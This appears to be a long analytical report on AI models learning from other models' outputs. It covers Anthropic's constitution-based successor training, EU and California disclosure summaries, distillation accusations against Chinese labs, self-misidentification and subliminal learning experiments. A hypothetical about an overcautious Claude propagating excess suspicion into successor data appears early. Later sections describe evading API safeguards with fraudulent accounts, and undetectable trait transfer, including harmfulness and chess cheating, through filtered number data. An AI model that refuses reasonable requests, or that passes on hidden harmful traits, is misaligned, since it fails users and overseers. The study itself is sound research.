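The constitution is Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. Anthropic says that post-training aimed to make Opus 5 an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in it, without explaining how. A post that introduced a new version of the constitution in January 2026 gives more detail. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the document to produce several kinds of training data:

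- material that helps a model learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
- responses that fit its values
- rankings of possible responses

Anthropic adds that it can use all of these to train future versions of Claude, which is a fairly explicit description of a successor loop. In Bai and colleagues' original method, the constitution supplied principles for critiques and comparisons. Claude now also writes the situations in which a later model learns to apply the constitution.

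As a hypothetical example, Claude might write a conversation in which a nurse asks about a dangerous drug dose, several possible replies, and a ranking of those replies. If Claude consistently treats such requests as more suspicious than the people who wrote the constitution intended, all three parts could repeat that reading, and the ranking might put the most guarded reply first. Because the constitution is a fixed text written by people, a reviewer could notice the error by comparing the data with it. Without that comparison, having the text would not correct the error.

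The post doesn't say which Claude models produced the data, which releases used it, or how much of the data people checked, so it is good evidence of Anthropic's general practice but weak evidence about any one model. OpenAI has made a comparable disclosure about released models, saying that it used deliberative alignment to train its o-series of reasoning models.

In 2025 Anthropic researchers fine-tuned models on large sets of synthetic documents to make them believe false facts, and found that model-written text can change what a model treats as true. The researchers made those models to study the technique, so the result doesn't mean that Anthropic trains Claude on such documents.

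CBS News reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic also warned investors about its models replicating their flaws in future models, which could be "difficult to detect or remediate". The warning is about recursive self-improvement, which includes models that write code and run research as well as those that write training data. Companies also list risks that may never happen, but the warning shows that Anthropic considers inherited flaws serious enough to mention to shareholders.

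### The EU's summary of training content

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose more about their training data than any of them has put in a system card. The European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* states that Article 53(1)(d) requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a standard template. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources a provider must disclose, alongside public and private datasets, scraped data and user data.

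In March 2026, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that only four providers had published the required summaries, all for small or open-source models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and the larger closed developers now publish them too.

The public summary of training content is mainly for copyright holders and people whose personal data a developer may have used. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the summary's purpose as making training data more transparent and helping people exercise their rights. This may explain why the template covers where data came from but not which stage of training used it.

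Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Opus 5 shows how a developer can fill in every field and still leave its teachers unidentified. The parts that concern model-written data are:

| Field | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Model dependencies | "Not applicable" |
| Amount of text | More than 10 trillion tokens, the highest option |
| Synthetic data used in training | Yes, both text and images |
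| General-purpose models on the market that generated it | Speech-to-text, language and vision-language models, with no names |
| Other models that generated it | Some unreleased Anthropic models, with no names |

Under "Model dependencies", the developer states whether it made the model by modifying an existing general-purpose model, for example by fine-tuning it, and if so, which one. The field covers inherited weights, not training on other models' text. Anthropic's answer means that it doesn't treat Opus 5 as a modified version of another model, even though the system card calls it an upgrade to Opus 4.8. The answers on synthetic data show that Opus 5 did learn from other models' text.

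The most useful statement for tracing a model's lineage is that some synthetic data was "generated by Anthropic models not available on the market". This means at least one internal model supplied training data for another Anthropic model. The source could be an older internal model, a specialist teacher, or an experimental model that Anthropic never planned to sell. If only some of the synthetic data came from unreleased Anthropic models, the rest came from other models, which could be released Claude models or another company's.

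The mention of speech-to-text models shows how much the label "synthetic" can cover. A lecture transcript and an invented answer to a medical question are both model output, but a person said nearly all of the words in the transcript, while the model supplied the content of the answer. A single percentage for synthetic data would count both. The answer about images is puzzling, because speech-to-text, language and vision-language models normally produce text. A language model can write code that draws a chart, so the answers don't necessarily conflict, but Anthropic doesn't explain them.

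Model-written text can also be covered by disclosure fields that don't mention synthetic data. Anthropic says it may train on users' chats and coding sessions if they allow it, and those chats include Claude's replies. It may also use "data derived from Anthropic employees' use of internal-only model versions". The summary doesn't specify whether this data includes the models' replies or only the employees' messages or ratings. If it includes the replies, text written by an unreleased model is listed under "user data".

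Model-written text can also enter training data through web crawls. Anthropic's crawler collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026, when chatbots wrote plenty of the text being published. The summary describes removing illegal content, but not removing model-written pages. Microsoft AI says it tried to exclude such pages for MAI-Thinking-1. Anthropic filters and classifies its data, so it may remove some of them without mentioning it.

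### How outsiders grade the summaries

Researchers at Trinity College Dublin have been checking the summaries against the law's aims. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* covers 80 summaries. The researchers have graded 64 of them, with separate grades for transparency and usefulness, and are still evaluating the other 16.

The AI Accountability Lab's *Methodology* calls a summary transparent if it presents its information clearly, accurately and consistently, and useful if it lets the people concerned understand the training process and act on what they learn. An accurate summary could still be of little use to an author who wants to know whether a developer trained on her books.

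The AI Accountability Lab's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) breaks the grades down into six measures, the first four for transparency and the last two for usefulness. Scores run from 0 to 100:

| Part of the summary | Clarity | Completeness | Consistency | Correctness | Accessibility | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic and other data | 26.15 | 30.85 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Whole summary | 55.95 | 39.67 | 100 | 83.67 | 54.21 | 46.33 |

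For synthetic and other data together, these give 51.21 for transparency and 41.46 for usefulness. The combined scores aren't simple averages, since the four transparency measures in that row average about 64. The row also includes Anthropic's answer about "other" sources, a brief mention of physical texts it had acquired, so neither figure is a score for synthetic data alone. The scores also don't measure how much synthetic data Anthropic used.

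The scores reflect the same weakness as the answers. The AI Accountability Lab notes that Anthropic doesn't list the models that generated its synthetic data, and rates the problems with clarity, completeness and comprehension in this part as severe. The perfect score for correctness calls for more caution, because outsiders can check whether the answers contradict public information but can't inspect the training data to see whether the answers omit a generator.

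The overall grades for closed developers are similar:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | D | F |
| Baguettotron and Monad, from the French developer Pleias | A+ | A+ |

The grades measure the quality of one legal document, so they are a poor guide to how much a developer has disclosed overall. Phi-4 has the lowest grades of all 64, yet Microsoft's technical report on it gives the shares of synthetic text, rewritten web pages and ordinary web pages in its pretraining data. DeepSeek-V4 also has low grades, despite a detailed report on its specialists.

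In a preliminary analysis, the AI Accountability Lab lists 46 models that it believes need an EU training-data summary but for which it couldn't find one. Among them are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. The last two have been used to teach other models. Opus 4.5 solved the tasks in Agent-R², and GPT-OSS-120B wrote programming examples for Nemotron 3 Ultra. Researchers who trace the data back to either teacher therefore have no EU summary of what that teacher was trained on.

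### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 to generative AI systems offered to Californians. According to Johnston's *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*, the law requires developers to disclose the sources and owners of their datasets, the number and types of data points, and other attributes. Developers must also say whether they used synthetic data generation. They may explain why they needed the synthetic data, but they don't have to name the model that generated it, state the amount, or identify the stage of training.

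The law's definition makes even a plain "yes" or "no" hard to interpret. It describes synthetic data generation as using seed data to create artificial data with some of the seed data's statistical characteristics. Self-Instruct, which began with 175 human-written tasks, fits this definition well. A model's answer to a real user's question fits less clearly, because the answer doesn't imitate the question. A judge model's score for a human-written answer may not fit at all, though it can influence the student model just as much. Two developers with the same pipeline could therefore give different answers in good faith.

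Johnston complains that Anthropic doesn't seem to take the law seriously, because its filing appears to be entirely AI-generated. He bases this on formatting common in Claude's documents, such as heavy use of headings and bullet points. Even if he is right, using a model to write a legal disclosure isn't evidence about how Anthropic trains its models.

### Which loops the disclosures establish

Closed developers have confirmed several individual hand-overs. The table separates what they state from what a longer chain would require.

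| Hand-over | What the developer states | What would make it a longer chain |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased Anthropic models to Opus 5 | Some synthetic data came from them | Evidence that they had trained on model outputs |
| Claude to later versions of Claude | Claude writes and ranks data that Anthropic can use for future versions | The versions involved in any one release |
| Attacker models to GPT-6 Astra | They generated training data | Evidence that they had trained on model outputs |
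| Gemini 1.5 Pro to 1.5 Flash | Distillation | Evidence that Flash taught a later model |
| A large teacher to Gemma 3 | Distillation in pretraining and post-training | The teacher's name and training data |

The case for a multi-generation loop is strongest at Anthropic. The company has used AI feedback since its first work on Constitutional AI, so a Claude model that writes data for its successor has very probably learned from model-written or model-judged data itself. The number of generations is unknown. The amount of text that passes between them is also unknown, because "can use" does not specify what Anthropic did for a particular model.

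Models at all four companies probably learn from their own samples within a training run, because both RL and rejection sampling work this way. But the cards don't describe using one checkpoint to write data for the next, as Meta's account of Llama 3 does. The disclosures also don't rule out training on output from other developers' models. Anthropic doesn't say who made the language models that generated its synthetic data, and the statements from OpenAI and xAI don't settle the question either.

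Developers disclose more about fresh data. Anthropic lists web pages, licensed datasets, user data and physical texts among Opus 5's sources, which rules out the simplest form of model collapse. But a mix like this in pretraining doesn't guarantee a similar mix in post-training. Phi-4's fine-tuning data was less than 0.1% of the length of its pretraining run, and models wrote all the responses in it.

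For the same reason, a percentage of synthetic data for each stage would be much more useful than an overall figure. The most valuable missing information is the name and version of each generator and the stage in which the developer used its output. Outsiders could then link closed models as they already link R1-Zero, R1 and Olmo 3. The EU template already has a field for the names of generators on the market, and Anthropic filled it with three types of model.

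## Evidence that developers train on rivals' outputs

Some developers disclose that they train on other companies' models. NVIDIA, for example, used text from DeepSeek and Z.ai models in the supervised fine-tuning data for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it happens within one company or when an open model's licence permits it.

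The dispute is about closed models. OpenAI restricts the use of its models' outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic forbids it without permission. A company that broke these terms would probably not say so in a technical report. The evidence therefore comes from the accusers' traffic records, researchers' papers and patents, and traces of a teacher model in other models' outputs.

### Anthropic's traffic records

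In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of training on Claude's outputs without permission. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What the requests targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading answers against rubrics; replies to political questions that would satisfy censors |
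| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents; tool use |

DeepSeek accounted for only about 1% of the total, but some of its requests used Claude as a grader. In a hypothetical case, DeepSeek could send Claude a proof written by DeepSeek's own model, ask for a score based on a list of criteria, and use that score as a reward in RL. Claude's prose would not enter the training data, so nobody could detect this use by looking for Claude's style in the student's answers.

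Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata and technical infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity. It detected MiniMax's requests before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during this period, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax specifically wanted the newest model's outputs, which is more consistent with training than with ordinary use. But Anthropic's post includes no logs, so outsiders can't check its attribution.

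Anthropic could see the requests and Claude's replies, but not normally the training run. A company might discard the replies, use them only for testing, or train an experimental model that it never releases. Linking the replies to a released model requires access to the model's training data, information from someone who worked on it, or a trace in the model itself.

None of the three companies had responded when Latent Space, an AI newsletter, covered the accusation.

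### The counts in September

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, accuses seven Chinese companies. It gives counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Uses that Anthropic describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | Reasoning examples for SFT; help with AI research |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | Answers for its own customers, some of them saved for training |
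| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | Answers for its own customers; reasoning examples for training |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | Cleaning reasoning traces; judging answers; writing tasks, solutions and tests |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | Data for SFT and RL; judging answers |

The totals cover different periods, so they are hard to compare directly. DeepSeek's total averages about 860,000 exchanges a day, and Alibaba's about 1.6 million. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic had also accused Alibaba earlier in the summer, when it counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

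Not every exchange yields a separate training example. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented its answers as their own models' work. Those answers become training data only if the companies save and train on them. Most of Z.ai's exchanges went into cleaning text it had already collected. An agent's session can also involve dozens of requests, each repeating much of the earlier conversation, so many exchanges may yield far fewer separate examples.

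The content of requests can be much stronger evidence of training than their number. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation pipeline and to launch and monitor training runs. Anthropic could therefore see part of the training process. It also says that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but doesn't explain how it connected the data to those releases. Alibaba's use of Claude for research may have revealed the connection.

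Other developers often use Qwen models as teachers. If Anthropic is right about Qwen, a student of Qwen 3.7 could pick up some of Claude's habits without its developer ever using Claude.

### OpenAI and Moonshot

On 30 September OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). OpenAI said the activity began on 1 July and rose sharply on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests (Hindustan Times, *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*). It later found related activity among more than 15,000 users, and says it had stopped all of it by 28 July.

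According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI tied only a core group of these users to Moonshot and wasn't sure that all of them belonged to the same operation. The 16,000 requests include only those that used one prompting technique, so the number can't be compared with Anthropic's totals.

This campaign is a poor explanation for Kimi K3 because Moonshot released that model on 16 July, only 15 days after the first requests that OpenAI reports and about a week before the peak. The data could have contributed to a later model. On 21 July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models for K3, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI president says Kimi K3 'pretty good'*.

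Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, went further and said he had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model (Herald Business' *OpenAI president says it's too early to judge* quotes his post). Anthropic's September report doesn't support the claim about Fable. It describes Moonshot as using mainly Claude Opus, and the only attempt on Fable it describes is one Z.ai abandoned. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late for K3 to have been trained on its outputs. Kratsios may have had evidence that he didn't publish.

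In late October the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on the outputs of GPT-6 Astra. NDTV's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* says the models trained on them were Kimi K3.1 Pro and an upgraded DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. DeepSeek launched its model on 17 October, about six weeks after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Six weeks is enough time to collect answers and fine-tune a model on them, but probably not to pretrain a new one, so any influence on DeepSeek's model probably came late in its training.

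The accusation that DeepSeek and Moonshot AI copied GPT-6 Astra's capabilities relies on anonymous people with direct knowledge, who could in principle know what happened inside the training run. But IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that nobody has published logs or training data that would confirm their account. None of the three companies had publicly confirmed it.

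### Papers that name their teachers

In November 2026 the news agency Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries the article, which describes three projects in some detail:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further.
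- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the responses, then trained smaller Qwen models on them.
- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for groups of agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to help train a smaller model to organise such work.

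In these papers, the researchers report which model they trained and what they trained it on, which traffic records can't show. But none of the three papers shows that a flagship product was trained on an American model's outputs. Shanghai Jiao Tong University doesn't develop Qwen, so its project is evidence about a modified copy, not the version Alibaba released. The Alibaba project is stronger evidence because its researchers work for Qwen's developer, but a research group can train a small Qwen model without its data reaching the team that builds the main one.

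An earlier Reuters review found the same pattern in more than 80 papers and patents (*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, Military Times, July 2026). Researchers in one military unit couldn't send classified code to an outside model after deployment, so they had GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. A group at the North University of China used Claude 3 Haiku to generate examples for a content-moderation text classifier. By 2026 both teacher models were far from the frontier, and the models trained on their outputs had narrow tasks.

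The documents Reuters found, which include job advertisements, company records and research papers, are better evidence of how common the practice is. Reuters also describes software that collects answers automatically and specialist workers who prepare them for training. An engineer who had worked at Alibaba said the practice appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay for one difficult answer and reuse it in many training runs.

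### What the accused say

Chinese officials don't dispute that companies distil models. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told US officials that distillation was a standard development technique and that they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property. They made no firm commitment, according to a US official cited by Reuters. Chinese government documents encourage distillation for use in manufacturing, but don't instruct companies to use American models as teachers. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Chinese developers had asked the industry ministry how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection of its output.

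Moonshot denied in July that it had built Kimi K3 by distillation and credited its own innovations. The model could still have learned from some of Claude's answers, even if Moonshot built it mainly by other means. To settle this, Moonshot would have to say whether it used any output from Claude or GPT models at any stage of training.

DeepSeek's most specific statements are about R1. During peer review of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI models. They also wrote that any text from OpenAI models in the last part of pretraining came from web pages, not from data they had added deliberately.

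RL also worked on Qwen2-Math-7B, which predates reasoning models. That makes the first statement plausible but doesn't prove it. The two statements also cover only some of the sources of R1's training data. R1 reused general answers written by DeepSeek-V2.5, and the statements don't cover what V2.5 had learned from. The paper dates from 2025, so it can't be used to rebut accusations about what DeepSeek did with Claude and Astra in 2026.

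### How much a rival's data helps

A US official told Reuters that the government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one of several factors, along with engineering and model design. Lambert and Anthropic have published the most detailed arguments on this question.

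Lambert responded to Anthropic's February accusation in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a post on his blog Interconnects. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to have a noticeable effect on its next model. But at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the requests from Moonshot and MiniMax would total 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's SFT data had about 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thought a set ten times larger would be reasonable, so the two companies had enough to improve their post-training meaningfully. He added that quantity is a crude measure, because training on a strong teacher's text sometimes makes a student model worse.

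Lambert's main argument is that the student has to generate its own attempts during RL, which takes most of the computing power. Another company's model can't do this for it. He therefore expects a rival's answers to be most useful in mid-training or early SFT, especially when a developer enters a new field. His example is CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which US models are far ahead. A few good answers can get a model started there, but the developer still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive RL. Those first answers matter less as RL accounts for more of a model's final performance.

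Anthropic claims a larger effect. It says that in its own research, distillation brought "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent tasks with fewer exchanges than the companies had collected. It also found that a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. But its September report gives no scores for these experiments and doesn't identify the student models, so readers can't tell whether the gain was large for a frontier model or only for a small one with little post-training.

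Anthropic's later count for DeepSeek, which covers just two weeks, is about 80 times as high as the earlier one, and this weakens part of Lambert's case. If the new figure is roughly right, quantity alone no longer shows that the effect was negligible.

His point about RL holds for the student's own text, but RL also requires tasks and rewards. Anthropic says that Z.ai used Claude to write tasks and tests and to judge answers, and that Xiaomi used it to reconstruct coding environments. Lambert accepts that a teacher can do such work, and in Interconnects' *The distillation panic* he lists verification for RL among the common uses of distillation. He doubts that this helps much, because model graders are unreliable and the strongest models cost too much to use throughout a run. A developer could avoid most of that cost by having Claude write the tasks once and reusing them.

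The think tank CNAS (2026) makes the more basic objection that SFT and RL can't be treated as separate contributions that add up to the final score. After SFT on a strong teacher's answers, a model can solve more of the problems it meets in RL, so it gets more rewards to learn from.

In Raoof and colleagues' experiments with terminal agents, RL helped Qwen3-8B far more after fine-tuning on a teacher's recorded attempts than it did alone. Some of the improvement that a developer would credit to RL thus depended on the teacher. But the student had only 8 billion parameters, and R1-Zero shows that a very large model can begin RL on mathematics without a teacher's examples. A rival's data probably saves companies like DeepSeek time and helps them extend their models to new fields sooner, but the public evidence doesn't show that it explains most of their progress.

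Which model a developer uses as a teacher may also matter less than the dispute suggests. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and Lambert thinks open-weight models are now strong enough to replace Claude or GPT for much of this work. If so, a Chinese developer that lost access to American APIs would lose less than one might expect from the number of exchanges.

Anthropic said on 12 October that new safeguards had reduced the data taken from Claude by 90 to 99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. If Claude's answers were essential to its rivals' models, those models should now improve more slowly. But the sources behind the report on Astra say the restrictions pushed the companies towards OpenAI, so steady progress wouldn't show that they could do without a rival's data.

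### Models that give the wrong name

Soon after DeepSeek released R1, users noticed that the company's assistant often said it was ChatGPT. WTOP's *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) quotes Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, who thought the most likely reason was that DeepSeek had trained it on millions of ChatGPT conversations. Lambert gives the same explanation for Chinese models that call themselves Claude, since SFT examples can include phrases like "I'm Claude".

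A model can also learn the wrong name from the web, where many pages quote ChatGPT introducing itself. If the developer doesn't train the model to give its own name, "ChatGPT" may be the most probable way to complete "I am". *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) found such confusion in seven of 27 models. The researchers compared the models' outputs and concluded that the cause was fabrication, not copying.

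A model's false claim to be a rival's model is stronger evidence that it was trained on the rival's outputs if it would be unlikely to make that claim otherwise. Suppose a model trained on Claude's answers calls itself Claude in 30% of tests, and one without such training does so in 3% (these numbers are invented). If the two cases seemed equally likely beforehand, a single "I'm Claude" raises the probability of training on Claude's answers to 91%. ChatGPT appears in far more web pages, so a model not trained on its answers might still call itself ChatGPT in 20% of tests. With the 30% figure unchanged, a single "I'm ChatGPT" would raise the probability to only 60%.

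Anthropic's September report raises the possibility that DeepSeek or Moonshot may have passed a customer's request to Claude. In that case, the reply "I'm Claude" was true and isn't evidence about the company's own model. Researchers can avoid this problem by downloading the published weights and running the model themselves.

### Similar wording and similar answers

Several studies have compared models' outputs on a larger scale. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) used a judge model to rate, from 1 to 5, how closely each model's answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, structure and content. Another version of GPT-4o scored about 4.2, as did Alibaba's Qwen-Max. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 3.5. The researchers also used adversarial questions to test whether models would misstate who had made them.

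They treated high similarity as a sign of distillation, but their scores measure only similarity. They also found more signs of distillation in base models than in post-trained models. If SFT on a rival's answers were the main source, these signs should appear or grow stronger during post-training. Their presence in base models suggests that much of the influence came from pretraining, through web pages or synthetic text that the developer had added.

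*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) compared models' responses to questions with many good answers. In one test, 25 models each wrote a metaphor about time 50 times, and most of the responses described time as either a river or a weaver. Across 100 open-ended prompts, the average similarity between two models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where 1 means the same content. DeepSeek-V3's similarity was 0.81 to GPT-4o and 0.82 to Qwen-Max.

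These scores don't show who copied whom. DeepSeek-V3 resembled another Chinese model slightly more than it resembled GPT-4o, and nearly all the models converged on the same two metaphors. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and contamination with synthetic text as possible causes, but say they can't give a firm answer because developers are secretive about training.

Models remain easy to tell apart despite such similarities. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify which of five assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a text, and it was right 97.1% of the time. Much of the signal was in word choice, but some remained after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the text. A student model can therefore resemble its teacher in many of its ideas and still have a recognisable style.

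In another experiment, the same researchers fine-tuned two different base models, from Meta and Google, on UltraChat, a public set of dialogues generated with ChatGPT. The classifier could then tell the two apart only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The models had come to write alike because they had learned from the same public dataset. Anyone comparing them with ChatGPT might have suspected that both had been trained on outputs secretly collected through OpenAI's API.

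*Who Taught You That?* (2025) tests whether a student's text can identify its teacher. The researchers trained small models for tasks such as summarising and tried to pick each one's teacher from a list of candidates. Overlap in words and phrases was unreliable. Recurring grammatical patterns, such as a preference for certain sequences of adjectives and nouns, worked better. But the method assumes that the real teacher is on the list and that the student had one main teacher, and neither assumption is safe for Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4.

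### Telling the explanations apart

Training on a rival's answers is one of four plausible reasons for two models to resemble each other. Each leads to different predictions:

| Reason for the resemblance | What researchers should find |
|---|---|
| Training on a rival's API output | A likeness to one version of one model, including its odd habits and mistakes, that grows during post-training |
| Model-written text on the web | A likeness already present in the base model, mostly to popular assistants, and none to models released after the crawl |
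| Shared public datasets | The same likeness in other models trained on the dataset, strongest on similar prompts |
| Similar training goals | Agreement on qualities that users and judges reward, but not on arbitrary details |

The web explanation has become more plausible over time. Graphite, a marketing firm, ran an AI detector on 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and estimated in 2025 that models were writing about half of new articles by late 2024. Detectors make mistakes, and developers filter what they crawl, so the share in training data may be much lower. Still, the training data of any model pretrained on recent pages probably includes a good deal of text from ChatGPT and its competitors.

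Similar training goals can produce similar answers without any shared text. If two developers reward clear structure and polite caution, their models may both answer a medical question with a short list and advice to see a doctor. A shared mistake is stronger evidence. Suppose Claude regularly attributes an obscure theorem to the wrong mathematician, an error that appears in no public dataset, and a later model names the same person. Similar rewards wouldn't explain that, although web pages that quoted Claude might.

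Researchers can partly test where a model's habit came from by checking which published checkpoints show it. DeepSeek, for example, released V3-Base, R1-Zero and R1. If V3-Base already has the habit, the fine-tuning for R1 can't be the original source. If only R1 has it, it is less likely to come from web text, though it could still come from a shared fine-tuning dataset. The most direct test is to train the same model with and without the suspected data, which only its developer can do.

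A developer could also mark its teacher model's outputs in advance. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) added a hidden statistical pattern to a teacher's text. They could detect it with high confidence in an open-weight student when only 5% of the student's training text carried the pattern. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to Herald Business. He didn't specify the kind of signal in the reported remarks. If he meant false names or familiar phrases, the other explanations still apply.

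A deliberate watermark would be stronger evidence, particularly if the company gave different patterns to randomly chosen groups of suspected accounts. Finding one of those patterns in a rival's model would show that some marked text had reached its training data, though the text could have come through a published dataset or a reseller. The test would not detect a company that used Claude only as a grader, because a score such as 4 out of 5 is too short to carry a watermark.

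## Experiments on what students inherit and what repeated training loses

When a student model's outputs resemble its teacher's, the student may have picked up the habit from the teacher, from the web or from a shared dataset. Researchers can determine the source by training copies of one student on data that differ only in their origin. Some experiments test which traits pass from teacher to student, and others measure what disappears when models train repeatedly on model outputs.

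### A love of owls in a list of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that never mentions it. Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then asked it to continue short lists of random numbers.
2. A program discarded every reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format.
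3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about owls.
4. They asked this student for its favourite animal in many different wordings. A control student learned from numbers that the model had written without the instruction.

The student named owls more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training. The researchers also tested a teacher that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the student's training data, but the student still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions. Control students did so less than 1% of the time.

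OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in these experiments, so *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment with open-weight models and added other traits. A Qwen2.5-7B student trained on ordinary numbers mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 78% for a student trained on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher. For one of the animals, a simple classifier trained to tell the teacher's numbers from ordinary ones did barely better than chance, so a developer who inspected such data would probably find nothing to remove.

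The effect varied by trait and model. Students trained on numbers from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did, and Ministral 8B showed almost no effect for any trait. The Qwen students in the animal experiments also gave a valid one-word answer only about half the time, so the training had damaged other behavior as well as their preferences.

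Students can also inherit more complicated traits this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words and had it answer 11,000 unrelated instructions. A student trained on those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters, while the teacher scored 95.2%. Another teacher replied in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers from the teacher, replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and never to prompts with a man's name. A third teacher cheated at computer chess. The student trained on its numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, up from 10.9%.

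Some of these results required training the student on more information than the teacher's text contains. Dubiński and colleagues trained the French and chess students just described on the teacher's 32 most probable tokens at each position. They also taught a teacher model to predict the outputs of a random neural network. A student trained on text sampled from that teacher learned only the answer format, while one trained on the teacher's probabilities learned part of the function.

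### When the effect appears

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect comes from fine-tuning the student with LoRA, as researchers usually do. LoRA saves compute by freezing a model's weights and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a number called its rank. In their experiments, transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and vanished when they trained all of the model's weights.

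In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) traced part of this pattern to the learning rate, which Nief and colleagues had kept the same for every rank. When Feng's team tuned it separately for each rank, the smallest add-ons transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

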